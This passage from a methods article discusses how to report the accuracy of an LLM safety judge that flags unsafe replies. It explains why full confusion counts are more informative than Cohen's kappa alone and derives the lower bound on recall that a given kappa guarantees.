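| Agreement between humans | Two raters both called 15 replies unsafe and disagreed on 11; Cohen's kappa 0.73. A third rater settled the 11 and called 5 of them unsafe |
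| Coefficient | Cohen's kappa, two classes, unweighted, judge against the settled labels: 0.63 |

This takes eight rows, and it lets readers answer questions that the evaluator didn't think of. Someone who wants to use judge M on a safer model, with 0.1% unsafe replies, can work out that about one flag in 20 would be correct. Someone who considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm can weight the errors that way and add them up.

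In the category row, judge M flagged one of the three unsafe replies about chemical weapons. That result is compatible with a recall anywhere from 6% to 79%, so nobody should rely on judge M for this category until people have labelled more replies of that kind.

### When one coefficient is enough

A single coefficient is enough when the question is about agreement itself. For example, two annotators testing a draft of their instructions have no reference label, and nobody will act on their verdicts yet. If both labels are common, the annotators can use kappa to judge whether the instructions need more work. When there are many raters and some labels are missing, Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose, and there is no single two-by-two table to report.

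A very high kappa can also be enough for a safety judge. For a given recall and prevalence, kappa is highest when the judge raises no false alarms. Setting *b* = 0 in the formula with the four counts gives

$$\kappa = \frac{2ad}{ad + (a+c)(c+d)} \le \frac{2ad}{ad + (a+c)d} = \frac{2a}{2a+c}$$

The last expression equals 2 × recall / (1 + recall). Solving for recall gives

$$\text{recall} \ge \frac{\kappa}{2 - \kappa}$$

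This holds at any prevalence, and precision has the same lower limit because kappa doesn't change when the judge and the reference swap places:

| Kappa | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|
| 0.41 ("moderate") | 26% |
| 0.61 ("substantial") | 44% |
| 0.81 ("almost perfect") | 68% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

An evaluator who needs a recall of at least 80% can therefore report kappa alone if it is 0.89 or higher. The lower end of kappa's confidence interval should also be at least 0.89, and the guarantee covers only outputs like those in the sample. Judge M's kappa of 0.63 guarantees a recall of only 46%, so the evaluator has to report the counts to show that the judge's recall was 90%.
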